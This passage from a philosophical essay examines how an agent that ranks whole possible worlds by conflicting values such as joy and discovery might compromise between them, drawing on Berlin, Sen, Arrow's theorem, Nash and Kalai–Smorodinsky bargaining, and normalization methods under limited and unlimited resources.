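He also believed in compromise, so on one reading he meant only that values clash at their maximum. Complete liberty rules out complete equality, but a world can have a good deal of both. Suppose liberty *L* and equality *E* both run from 0 to 1, and a world can have any combination for which *L*² + *E*² is at most 1. The perfect world, with 1 of each, is impossible. But an agent that ranks worlds by *L* + *E* still has a best one, with about 0.71 of each and a total of about 1.41, compared with 1 for complete liberty and no equality.

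So even if Berlin is right that there is no perfect world, there may still be a best one. On this reading, his claim does not apply to values such as joy and discovery when matter is unlimited, because they then have no maximum levels that could conflict.

### Dworkin's reply

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the unity of value in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He thought that concepts such as liberty and equality need interpretation, and that the best interpretation of each supports the others. For example, a law against assault conflicts with liberty if liberty is the freedom to do whatever one likes, but not if it is the freedom to do as one likes while respecting other people's rights.

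Going by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of his position, Berlin would answer that ending such conflicts for good means transforming the values, which amounts to abandoning them. Someone who valued the wider freedom has still lost something, whatever we call what remains.

When an agent ranks worlds by its own terminal values, whether it can reconcile those values depends largely on how definite they are. An agent with only a vague idea of what it wants from liberty and equality may find, after working out that idea, that the two never conflicted. But if it definitely wants both no suffering anywhere and people comforting others in real pain, it cannot reconcile the two without changing what it wants.

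### Limits on an omnipotent chooser

Leibniz thought that even God faces conflicts of this kind. He called individuals *compossible* if they can exist in the same world. On his view, a complete individual is defined by all its properties, which also settle how it relates to everyone else, so one individual's existence can rule out another's. For example, there could be a Maria who is an only child, or a man who is that same Maria's brother, but no world contains both.

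The best world may therefore leave out the best individual. Suppose Anna would add 10 to the value of a world, and Ben and Carl would add 7 each, but Anna cannot exist in the same world as either of them. A world with Ben and Carl is worth 14, so it is better than a world with Anna.

Leibniz also wrote, in 1686, that the simplicity of God's methods is in balance with the richness of their effects. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had discussed a similar trade-off in 1680. He explained that rain falls on the sea as well as on the fields because God acts through simple, general laws, and laws that watered only the crops would have to be far more complicated. If an agent values simple laws for their own sake, extra matter does not remove this conflict, because it does not make a complicated law simpler.

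Berlin came across Malebranche's idea in his twenties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took it to mean that simplicity and goodness are incompatible, called this an "odd interesting view" in a letter of 1933, and later became convinced it was true. He differs from Leibniz on whether such values can be balanced. To balance simplicity against richness, God needs a measure of how much of one is worth how much of the other, and Berlin denied that values in general have a common measure.

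### Values without a common measure

Values with no common measure are called *incommensurable*. Berlin seems to have meant that there is no common measure for weighing any two values in the abstract, and no general procedure for settling conflicts between them. But he thought people can make reasonable choices in particular cases, where "the concrete situation is almost everything".

This leaves some hope for an agent comparing complete worlds, since nothing is more concrete than a complete world. The agent might be able to judge that one world is better than another without a general rule for trading liberty against equality. But it would need to judge each pair of worlds separately, and it might be unable to judge some pairs, or its judgments might be inconsistent with each other.

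*Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's lecture slides on Sen's work, gives an example of a gap in a ranking. Someone can save a life, win a sum of money or win a larger sum. They cannot rank saving the life against either sum, but they prefer the larger sum to the smaller one. They don't consider the life and the smaller sum equally good, because then the larger sum would be better than the life. None of the three options is best, but saving the life and winning the larger sum are both undominated.

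Sen calls choosing an undominated option *maximizing*, as opposed to *optimizing*. An agent with an incomplete ranking can always maximize if it has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles. It can start with any option and keep moving to a better one. It never returns to an option it has left, so it must eventually reach one that no other option beats.

With infinitely many options, this method may never finish. Suppose an agent values both quiet and festivity, and all communities in a world must be the same kind. World Q*n* has *n* quiet communities and world F*n* has *n* festive ones. More communities of the same kind are always better, but the agent cannot compare a quiet world with a festive one.

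| Quiet worlds available | Festive worlds available | Undominated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q5 | F1 to F5 | Q5 and F5 |
| Q1, Q2, Q3, … without end | F1, F2, F3, … without end | None |
| Q1 to Q5 | F1, F2, F3, … without end | Q5 |

The last row is awkward for anyone who thinks an agent should choose an undominated world whenever there is one. Q5 is the only undominated world, but only because the series of quiet worlds ends there. The agent does not think Q5 is better than a world with a million festive communities, or even a world with one.

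Infinitely many worlds can also be undominated. If the agent has no way to weigh conscious life against an empty universe, α and β have no definite values. A world with more beings is always better by one value and worse by the other, so every world is undominated.

Maximizing can also go wrong when an agent makes several choices in a row. Someone who holds the larger sum may trade it for the chance to save the life, since neither is better, and then trade that chance for the smaller sum for the same reason. They end up with less money than they started with and have saved nobody. An agent that builds its world in stages therefore has to remember which options it has already turned down.

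Sen also argues that preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. An agent that ranks complete worlds can take this into account, because a world includes its own history. The agent may prefer a world whose inhabitants chose between quiet and festivity to one where the agent chose for them, even if they live the same way in both.

### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes such things as *on a par*.

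Her argument relies on a chain of small changes. Suppose an agent is sure that a world with a trace of discovery and nothing else is worse than a world with 30 units of joy, so the two worlds are comparable. Suppose we then add discovery to the first world, a little at a time, until it has 20 units. If no addition that small can make comparable worlds incomparable, the two worlds are still comparable at the end. Yet the agent may deny that either is better or that they are equally good, since one more unit of joy would not make the second world better than the first. Critics reply that the same kind of argument seems to prove that no number of grains makes a heap.

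If two worlds are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is best, though both may be undominated.

According to the philosopher James Okapal, Chang also thinks that for every conflict there is some more comprehensive value that makes a rational resolution possible, though different conflicts may call for different ones. This may be enough for choosing between two options, but it may not be enough for ranking worlds. If one comprehensive value puts A above B, a second puts B above C, and a third puts C above A, the agent can settle every pair and still have no best world among the three.

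### Putting one value first

*Lexical priority* is a rule for completing the ranking that works like alphabetical order. The agent compares worlds by its most important value and uses the next value only to break ties.

If joy comes first and the agent has 10 units of matter, it makes 30 units of joy and no discovery. It prefers that world to one with 29.99 units of joy and any amount of discovery. As long as more joy is possible, the agent can improve any world that contains discovery by using the matter for joy instead, so discovery has no effect on what it makes, even though discovery is one of its terminal values. If joy can take any value in a continuous range, real numbers also cannot represent this ranking, for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

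Lexical priority works better if the first value can be fully satisfied. Suppose joy comes first, but only up to 12 units. The agent then uses 4 units of matter to produce that much joy and the other 6 to produce 12 units of discovery.

"No suffering anywhere" can also be fully satisfied, but giving it priority puts the other values at risk if the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent ranks its options first by the chance of any suffering, and every world with conscious beings carries some chance of it, however small. The agent will then choose an empty world, however much joy the other worlds would contain. Berlin rejected lexical rules, though he said that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering.

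Philosophers of science have debated a similar rule for choosing between scientific theories. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, recounts that Samir Okasha considered and rejected giving accuracy absolute priority, while Marcel Weber thought that fruitfulness, a theory's ability to lead to new findings, should have it. In engineering, Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson denied that it could be rational to let one criterion decide everything.

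### Voting among one's own values

An agent that doesn't want its ranking to depend on a single value could use majority rule, counting one world as better than another if it is better by most of the agent's values.

Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, shows how this can fail. He imagines ranking the work of three philosophers by depth, elegance and funniness:

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
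| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness, so voting produces a cycle. If these were three worlds, each would be beaten by another, even though there are only three and their scores are definite. With finitely many options, an incomplete ranking without cycles always leaves at least one option unbeaten.

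The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not confined to majority voting. His theorem is about combining the rankings of several people, but one can apply it to the rankings that an agent's separate values give. If there are at least three worlds and a finite number of values, no rule for combining the rankings meets all these conditions:

- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
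- The rule works however the separate values rank the worlds.
- If one world is better than another by every value, it is better overall.
- The overall order of two worlds depends only on how each value orders those two.
- No single value always decides, whatever the others favour.

Lexical priority breaks the last condition, and majority voting breaks the first.

Economists have long suspected that something like this happens inside individuals. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that in many economic situations neither ordinal nor cardinal utility can represent people's preferences even approximately, because utility requires transitivity. He also considered majority rule among the dimensions of one person's preferences. Steedman and Krause (1986) wrote about Arrow's theorem and the individual decision-taker.

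One response is to leave some of the comparisons in a cycle undecided. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proves that the agent must leave at least two undecided. If it keeps the verdicts that Dina beats Ellie and Ellie beats Fumi, transitivity implies that Dina beats Fumi, so the agent cannot stay neutral between Dina and Fumi. If it keeps only the verdict that Dina beats Ellie, then Dina and Fumi are both undominated. Eckersley recommends such partial rankings for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, but he says the greatest difficulty is knowing how a system should act when it cannot rank its options.

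### Does Arrow's theorem apply to one agent?

An agent has only one set of values, so it may not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes related theorems from 1976 that apply to a single set. These theorems replace the condition about pairs of worlds with *neutrality*, which requires that if each value ranks A against B as it ranks C against D, the overall ranking must do the same.

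An agent can reasonably reject neutrality. Suppose world A has a trillion more units of joy than world B, but B has one more unit of discovery. World C has only one more unit of joy than world D, and D has one more unit of discovery. Joy favours A and C, and discovery favours B and D, but the agent might still choose A over B and D over C.

Majority voting gives a complete and transitive ranking, with no cycles, if an odd number of voters each have a favourite point on a single scale and like options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The entry's example is three bears choosing how hot their porridge should be.

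Values that conflict over a single quantity can fit this pattern. Suppose that by one value more conscious beings are better, by another fewer are better, and by a third the ideal number is 100. A world with 100 beings wins every vote, because the second and third values rank it above any world with more beings, and the first and third rank it above any world with fewer. The agent then has a best world even if resources are unlimited.

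Values that concern different things often lack this structure. Gaertner describes a choice among four designs of increasing power, judged by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. The first design beats the second, the second beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first, each on two of the three criteria.

The *Borda count* avoids cycles by giving each world points for its position in each ranking. With four worlds, first place earns 4 points, second place 3, and so on. But the order of two worlds can then depend on which others are available. Suppose one value ranks the worlds A, C, D, B, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. A has 10 points and B has 9. If C and D become impossible, B wins by 5 points to 4, although A and B haven't changed. If there are infinitely many worlds, a ranking may have no first place, and the agent may then be unable to assign the points.

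### Comparing amounts

Voting ignores how much better one option is than another. In Muñoz's example, adding up the scores gives totals of 11, 7 and 3, which put Dina first and Fumi last, with no cycle. Arrow's theorem does not rule out adding scores, because his framework uses only the order of the options, not the size of the differences between them. Sen and others have argued for including this kind of information.

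The sums mean something only if the units are comparable. If we measured funniness in units a tenth as large, the scores would be 10, 0 and 20. Dina's total would be 20, Ellie's 7 and Fumi's 21, so Fumi would come first. Gaertner reports a similar objection from Jacob Stegenga, who thinks that in most cases of interest in science we can only rank theories by each criterion and cannot compare the amounts.

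Grading requires less information than summing. An agent could grade each world as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible by each of its values, then rank worlds by their middle grade. With an odd number of values, this method meets versions of Arrow's conditions that use grades instead of rankings. The agent must still assume that a "good" amount of joy is comparable with a "good" amount of discovery.

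Because there are only five grades, some feasible world always has a middle grade that no other feasible world exceeds. So the agent has a best world even if joy and discovery have no limit, but it gets one by ignoring any improvement that does not change the middle grade.

If the agent knows how much joy a unit of discovery is worth, it can add up its values. If it doesn't know the rate, Arrow's theorem is no reason to think that one exists. But a rough idea of the rate may be enough to choose the best world it can make. With 10 units of matter, the agent should make only joy if a unit of discovery is worth less than 1.5 units of joy. If it is sure only that the rate is between 1 and 1.4, it cannot rank a world with 30 units of joy against one with 25 units of discovery, but the world with 30 units of joy is still the best it can make from its matter.

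## Rules for compromise and the limits they depend on

An agent that has no rate for trading joy against discovery may still want to be fair to both values. Economists have several rules for compromising between people who want different things, and an agent can apply the same rules to its own values. Some rules produce a rate, while others determine a world directly.

Suppose again that the agent has 100 units of matter, each yielding 3 units of joy or 2 of discovery. We can write a world with 150 units of joy and 100 of discovery as (150, 100). The *ideal point* combines the highest level that each value could reach alone, so here it is (300, 200). No feasible world reaches it, because that would take 200 units of matter. The *disagreement point* is the level of each value without a compromise. We can set it at (0, 0) by assuming that the agent would otherwise leave its matter unused.

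### Weighted sums

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that two conditions largely settle the form of the agent's overall ranking:

- The agent's overall preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on lotteries, and so do the preferences that each value gives on its own.
- If two lotteries are equally good by every value, the agent is indifferent between them.

The agent's overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities under each separate value. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, so several others followed, including one by Peitler and Schlag (2024) in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*.

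Two coin tosses show why the theorem holds. The first is between a world with only 30 units of joy and a world with only 20 units of discovery. The second is between an empty world and a world with those amounts of both. If each value's utility is simply the amount of its good, both tosses have an expected utility of 15 for joy and 10 for discovery, so the agent must be indifferent between them. It can be indifferent only if 20 units of discovery add as much utility to a world with 30 units of joy as to a world with none. The agent with utility *J* × *D* is not indifferent, because its expected utility is 0 for the first toss and 300 for the second.

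Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Unless a unit of discovery counts for exactly 1.5 units of joy, the break-even rate we found earlier, the weighted sum favours making only one of the goods. At exactly 1.5, every world that uses all the matter is tied. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that maximizing a suitable weighted sum can lead to any undominated outcome, apart from the need to resolve ties. In this example, no weights make (150, 100) the only winner, so choosing it requires some other way to break the tie.

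Weighted sums do not require a limit on value. If matter is unlimited, an agent that knows its weights can still rank every finite world, though none is best. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends Harsanyi's result to infinite populations. An agent that doesn't know its weights, however, needs a method for setting them, and the usual methods depend on limits.

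### Distance from the ideal

Po-Lung Yu and Milan Zeleny, who studied decisions with several objectives, proposed in 1973 that we choose the feasible option closest to the ideal point.

The answer depends on how we measure distance. If we measure it in a straight line and treat a unit of joy and a unit of discovery as equal steps, the closest world to (300, 200) has about 208 units of joy and 62 of discovery. If we then count discovery in units a tenth as large, without changing the worlds themselves, the closest world has about 7 units of joy and 196 of the original units of discovery.

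We can avoid this by measuring each shortfall as a fraction of the ideal. A world with 150 units of joy then falls short by 1/2, whatever unit we use for joy. On the straight-line measure, the closest world is now (150, 100), which falls short by half on both values. It is also the best world if we minimize the larger shortfall. If we minimize the sum of the shortfalls, every world that uses all the matter is tied, because moving a unit of matter from joy to discovery adds 1/100 to joy's shortfall and subtracts 1/100 from discovery's.

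Taking fractions requires a finite ideal. If joy has no upper limit, every finite amount of joy falls infinitely short.

### The Nash rule

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule for two people bargaining over an outcome. For each feasible outcome, they multiply their two gains over the disagreement point, and they choose the outcome with the largest product.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the agent maximizes *J* × *D*. As we saw earlier, an even division of the matter does this, giving (150, 100). Counting discovery in smaller units multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change which world has the largest product.

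Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes:

- The result is undominated.
- The result does not depend on the units or the zero points of the utilities.
- The result does not depend on which party has which name.
- If some options become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

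The theorem assumes that the feasible set is compact and *convex*. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, since a coin toss between two worlds gives the average of their utilities. Convexity ensures that only one point maximizes the product. Some later work allows several, but *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), for example, still assumes compactness, because otherwise the product may have no maximum.

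The Nash rule's choice depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose that without a compromise the agent would make 150 units of joy and stop, so the disagreement point is (150, 0). The rule then divides only the remaining 50 units of matter equally and chooses (225, 50). For two people, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if their talks failed. There are no talks when a single agent weighs its own values, so the agent has to decide what counts as failure.

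### Kalai–Smorodinsky and a cap on discovery

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's conditions and arrived at another rule. Their rule selects the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, so each value gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (300, 200), and the last feasible point is (150, 100), the same world as under the Nash rule. The two rules come apart if the agent values only the first 60 units of discovery. The ideal point is then (300, 60):

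- Under the Nash rule, the even split would now waste 40 units of discovery. The product is largest when the agent uses 30 units of matter to reach the cap and the other 70 for joy, which gives (210, 60).
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both values get a fraction *t* of their ideal. That takes 100*t* units of matter for joy and 30*t* for discovery, so *t* = 100/130, or about 77%. The result is about (231, 46).

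The Nash rule therefore gives discovery its maximum and joy 70% of its maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both the same proportion of their maximums, although the last units of discovery require giving up little joy relative to the share of discovery's maximum they add.

A looser cap on discovery shows which of Nash's conditions is in dispute. Suppose the agent values only the first 120 units of discovery. The Nash rule still chooses (150, 100), because that world is still feasible and the cap only makes worlds with more discovery less attractive. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses (187.5, 75), because the ideal level of discovery has fallen from 200 to 120. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) criticizes Nash's independence condition for ignoring such changes, since the parties' bargaining power may shift when the feasible set shrinks. This objection seems weaker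 when the conflict is between one agent's values, which have no bargaining power. But someone who thinks fairness means equal progress towards an ideal still has a reason to take changes in the ideal into account.

The Nash rule can also give a value less when the agent's options improve in that value's favour. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* recounts that Kalai and Smorodinsky noticed this in the original paper. With the cap at 60, suppose a new technique produces discovery as a by-product of joy, making (300, 50) feasible, along with any mixture of it and the old worlds. At every level of joy, the agent can now have at least as much discovery as before. Yet the Nash rule's choice moves from (210, 60) to (300, 50), which reduces discovery by 10 units, because the product rises from 12,600 to 15,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky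 rule's choice moves to about (268, 54), which has more of both goods than its earlier choice.

I don't think this counts heavily against the Nash rule in this case. A person who lost out because of a new technique might complain, but the agent has given up 10 units of discovery to gain 90 of joy. Whether that is a good trade depends on an exchange rate between joy and discovery, which the agent lacks.

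The number of values on the list can also affect the compromise. If the agent lists joy twice, the symmetric Nash rule maximizes *J* × *J* × *D* and gives two thirds of the matter to joy, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives half. Treutlein regards a similar result as a fault in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because two people who share a goal get no more than one person would. For a single agent, the result seems desirable, since listing a value twice should not make it count double.

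### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar problem, since the theories may have no common unit. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the theories as parties to a bargain. They use a version of the Nash rule that raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it. If someone has 75% credence that only joy matters and 25% that only discovery does, the rule maximizes *J*^0.75 × *D*^0.25 and chooses (225, 50).

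The exponents also keep the result the same if the person lists one theory twice and divides its credence between the two copies.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining is only a metaphor here and that no fact settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several disagreement points:

- The worst level for each theory, among either all the options or only the undominated ones.
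- A lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to the person's credence in it.
- Something outside the theories, such as doing nothing.

If the joy and discovery theories have equal credence, the lottery is a coin toss between 300 units of joy with no discovery and 200 units of discovery with no joy. On average this gives 150 units of joy and 100 of discovery. Negotiation cannot improve on the lottery for both theories, because no feasible option is better for both.

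The Nash rule has an appealing result for charity. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, James is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with helping animals. If each theory's value is linear in money, maximizing expected value means giving all his money to one cause, unless every way of dividing it is equally good. The Nash rule can recommend splitting the money, as many people in his position want to do. But under the same rule, it would be just as good to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin, so the rule may recommend splitting for the wrong reason.

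Their other main objection concerns how much the agent decides at once. Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give her money to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people nearby. One theory cares mostly about the money and the other mostly about the killing:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
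| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one choice, with a disagreement point of (−10, −10), she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, and the value is 9 under both theories. So the rule's recommendation depends on how she divides up her decisions, and in practice nobody can consider all their decisions together.

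An agent that chooses a complete world does not have Jenny's problem, because it makes only one choice. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the feasible set is bounded, and this is hardest to defend for such an agent. There may be no limit to how much joy a possible world could contain, whereas a person's charity budget is limited.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximizing expected value, with some way of putting the theories on a common scale. In the published version of their paper (2024), they call it an open question which approach is better.

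### Range and variance

One way to put values on a common scale is to rescale each so that they all have the same spread. The agent can then add them up, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

*Range normalization* gives each value's worst option a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Without a cap, a unit of matter adds 1/100 to the total score whether it is used for joy or discovery, so all allocations that use all the matter tie. If discovery is capped at 60, a unit of matter still adds 1/100 when used for joy, but it adds 1/30 when used for discovery, up to the cap. The agent therefore produces discovery up to the cap and uses the remaining matter for joy, which gives 210 joy and 60 discovery.

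Peitler and Schlag favour this method because the two bargaining rules conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. In the example without a cap, both rules rank a coin toss between (300, 0) and (0, 200) above getting either world for certain. By independence, an agent that prefers the toss to all joy must also prefer all discovery to all joy. But the agent also prefers the toss to all discovery, so it must prefer all joy to all discovery, which is a contradiction.

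Range normalization can be derived by slightly weakening Arrow's conditions. In one version, the scale depends only on the feasible options, and in the other, on everything possible in the setting. Both versions assume that an option doesn't affect the scale if, for each party, some mixture of the other options is exactly as good. An option that falls between every party's best and worst options can therefore be ignored when setting the scale.

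MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) object to this feature in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under the first. It therefore implies that Sophie should not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Yet she is unlikely to face any choice involving the extreme worlds that set the scale for utilitarianism.

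They prefer *variance normalization*, which gives each theory the same average squared distance from its mean, because they want theories with equal credence to have equal influence. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice. If we write each theory as a list of numbers, one for each option, the straight-line distance from that list to the nearest list of equal numbers is proportional to the theory's standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Equal variance therefore puts every theory equally far from having no influence. Other measures of distance support other methods, including range normalization, so the argument is suggestive but not a proof. They also suggest, more speculatively, that variance normalization could help to combine incommensurable goods such as human welfare and the environment.

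To calculate a variance, the agent must decide how much weight to give each possible world, and worlds that it would never choose can then determine the result. Suppose it gives equal weight to (300, 0), (0, 200) and a wasteful world, (150, 0). The standard deviation is about 122 for joy and 94 for discovery, so a unit of matter adds 3/122 = 0.025 if used for joy and 2/94 = 0.021 if used for discovery, and the agent makes only joy. If the wasteful world is (0, 100) instead, the agent makes only discovery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest comparing only undominated options to avoid such effects, which restores the tie in this example.

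Treutlein raises a different objection, that variance normalization can make a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his example, two parties can each get 0 without compromising, but the normalized sum favours an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other. A person could refuse such a deal, but when the compromise is between an agent's own values, the agent may reasonably accept a loss in one value for a larger gain in another, as it would if it knew the exchange rate between them.

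Unlike range normalization, variance normalization can work for an unbounded value if large amounts are unlikely enough. If *n* units of joy have a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the variance is 2, although there is no highest amount. But if 2ⁿ units have a probability of 1/2ⁿ, as in the St Petersburg lottery, the variance is infinite and the method can't give joy a usable scale. Even a finite variance only determines how much weight each value gets, and the weighted sum still has no maximum if matter is unlimited.

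### What happens as matter increases

The rules need different things from the agent, but most need either a limit on each value or a limit on the feasible set:

| Rule | What it takes as input | Result with discovery capped at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each value | Depends on the weights |
| Straight-line distance, in fractions of the ideal | The ideal point | About (217, 55) |
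| Nash | The disagreement point | (210, 60) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The disagreement point and the ideal point | About (231, 46) |
| Range normalization | The best and worst level of each value | (210, 60) |
| Variance normalization, with each split of the matter weighted equally | A weight for each world | (210, 60) |

If one value has a cap, compromise gives up a smaller share of the ideal as the amount of matter grows. With 1,000 units of matter and discovery capped at 60, the ideal point is 3,000 for joy and 60 for discovery. The Nash rule gives (2,910, 60), which is 97% of the ideal for joy and all of it for discovery. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about 97% of each. The losses are small because discovery needs only 30 of the 1,000 units to reach its cap.

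Without a cap, more matter does not help in proportion:

| Units of matter | Share of ideal without a cap, either rule | Nash, discovery capped at 60 (joy / discovery) | Kalai–Smorodinsky, discovery capped at 60 (each value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 70% / 100% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 97% / 100% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.7% / 100% | 99.7% |

With *R* units of matter and no cap, the ideal point is (3*R*, 2*R*) and both rules give (1.5*R*, *R*). Increasing *R* enlarges the triangle of feasible worlds without changing its shape. According to *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, every standard bargaining rule gives each party at least half its ideal gain on such a triangle. No world here can give both values more than half their ideal gains.

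An agent with a trillion times as much matter has a trillion times as much joy and discovery, but each value is still at half of what it could have had alone. Adding matter never reduces the proportion lost to compromise. If matter is unlimited, the ideal point disappears, so there is nothing to take half of. The proportion is 50% for every finite amount of matter, so its limit is also 50%, but no world corresponds to that limit.

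This constant proportion depends on both values being linear. If they are instead the square roots of joy and discovery, an even split gives each about 71% of its ideal at every level of matter. If they are the logarithms of 1 + *J* and 1 + *D*, an even split gives each about 87% with 100 units of matter and 95% with a million. If returns diminish fast enough, as they do here, the share can approach 100% as matter increases, even though neither value has a ceiling. But these agents still have no ideal point once matter is unlimited.

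### When no world is undominated

Suppose matter is unlimited, and joy and discovery conflict only because they use the same matter. Then for any finite world with joy *J* and discovery *D*, the world (*J* + 1, *D* + 1) is also feasible and has more of both. Every finite world is therefore dominated, and the agent can see this without any exchange rate between the two goods.

The bargaining rules then cannot give an outcome, because they select a point on the frontier, where more of one good means less of the other, and there is no frontier. The product *J* × *D* has no maximum, and there is no ideal point to draw a line to.

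It also never has to trade one good for the other, because new matter can supply more of either. An exchange rate could still help it compare (1,000, 2,000) with (2,000, 1,000), but it never has to settle for either, because (2,000, 2,000) is better than both. Its values no longer conflict, so its only remaining problem is deciding where to stop.

A trade-off remains when the conflict is logical. Suppose every community is either silent or musical. One value increases with the share of silent communities, and the other with the share of musical ones. In any finite world with communities, the two shares add up to 1, however many communities there are. If we take a world with no communities as the disagreement point and count it as (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both choose a world where half the communities are silent and half are musical. Both rules work here despite the unlimited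 matter because neither share can exceed 1.

Other logical conflicts have no such limit. If having more conscious beings is better by one value and worse by the other, there is no ideal point, because there is no highest number of beings. The Nash rule does not help either, because any change from the agent's disagreement point, whatever number of beings that is, would satisfy one of the values less. The "compromise" is therefore to stay at that number.

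If the agent can use lotteries, one unlimited value is enough to leave the Nash rule with no best option. Suppose no world can contain both joy and discovery, joy has no limit, and discovery is limited to 200 units. A coin toss between *J* units of joy and 200 units of discovery gives an expected *J*/2 units of joy and 100 units of discovery. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is 50*J*, which rises without limit as *J* does. The agent therefore always prefers a toss with a larger prize of joy, even though the expected amount of discovery stays at 100 units.

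### Shares and growth rates

An agent that cannot choose a best compromise might still choose how to divide what it has. Some recent proposals about moral uncertainty take this approach. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores giving each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, then letting the theories bargain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who might give 60% of her donations to one cause and 40% to another.

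With 100 units of matter, a 60–40 split between joy and discovery gives (180, 80). The agent doesn't need an ideal point to apply this rule, and it can use the same split for any finite amount of matter. So we could describe a compromise as a sequence of worlds instead of a single one. Under an even split, *R* units of matter give (1.5*R*, *R*). As *R* increases, both goods grow without limit, with 3 units of joy for every 2 of discovery. An agent could want this balance even if there is no size at which it wants to stop.

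The difficulty is that the result depends on the sequence. Here are three ways to build up to the same unlimited set of worlds, with the Nash compromise at each stage:

| What the agent can have at stage *n* | Compromise | Share of each ideal | Joy per unit of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*n* units of joy, 2*n* of discovery, or a mixture | (1.5*n*, *n*) | 50% | 1.5 |
| *n*² units of joy, *n* of discovery, or a mixture | (*n*²/2, *n*/2) | 50% | *n* |
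| Up to *n* units of each, with no competition | (*n*, *n*) | 100% | 1 |

Every finite combination of joy and discovery becomes feasible at some stage of each sequence. But under compromise, each value reaches only half its ideal in the first two sequences and its full ideal in the third. Joy stays in proportion to discovery in the first and third sequences, but eventually far exceeds it in the second. The unlimited set of worlds doesn't determine which sequence the agent should use, so it doesn't determine a fair share either.

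Some losses also have no effect on long-run shares. Suppose the agent wastes √*R* of its *R* units of matter and splits the rest evenly. With a million units it wastes 1,000, and the waste grows with *R*, but each value's share of its ideal still approaches 50%. A rule based only on the limit would rank this plan equal to one without waste. The agent could add a rule that prefers more of both goods at every stage, much as the overtaking criterion compares running totals, but that rule would still depend on the order of the stages.

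For an agent that spreads through the universe, the matter it controls at each date might provide a natural sequence. The agent could then put half of each new unit of matter into joy and half into discovery. If its history never ends and it keeps finding more matter, the complete world contains infinite amounts of both. The same is true if it gives discovery only one unit of matter in every thousand, and the two worlds differ only in how fast each good accumulates. An agent that can choose any finite world at once, without having to build it, has no dates from which to calculate a rate.

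## Sharing a finite universe between conflicting values

Most rules for compromising between joy and discovery give no answer when matter is unlimited. An agent in our universe may never face that problem, because physics appears to limit how much matter it can reach and what it can do with that matter. The agent would then have to divide a finite amount of matter between its values.

### Physical limits on value

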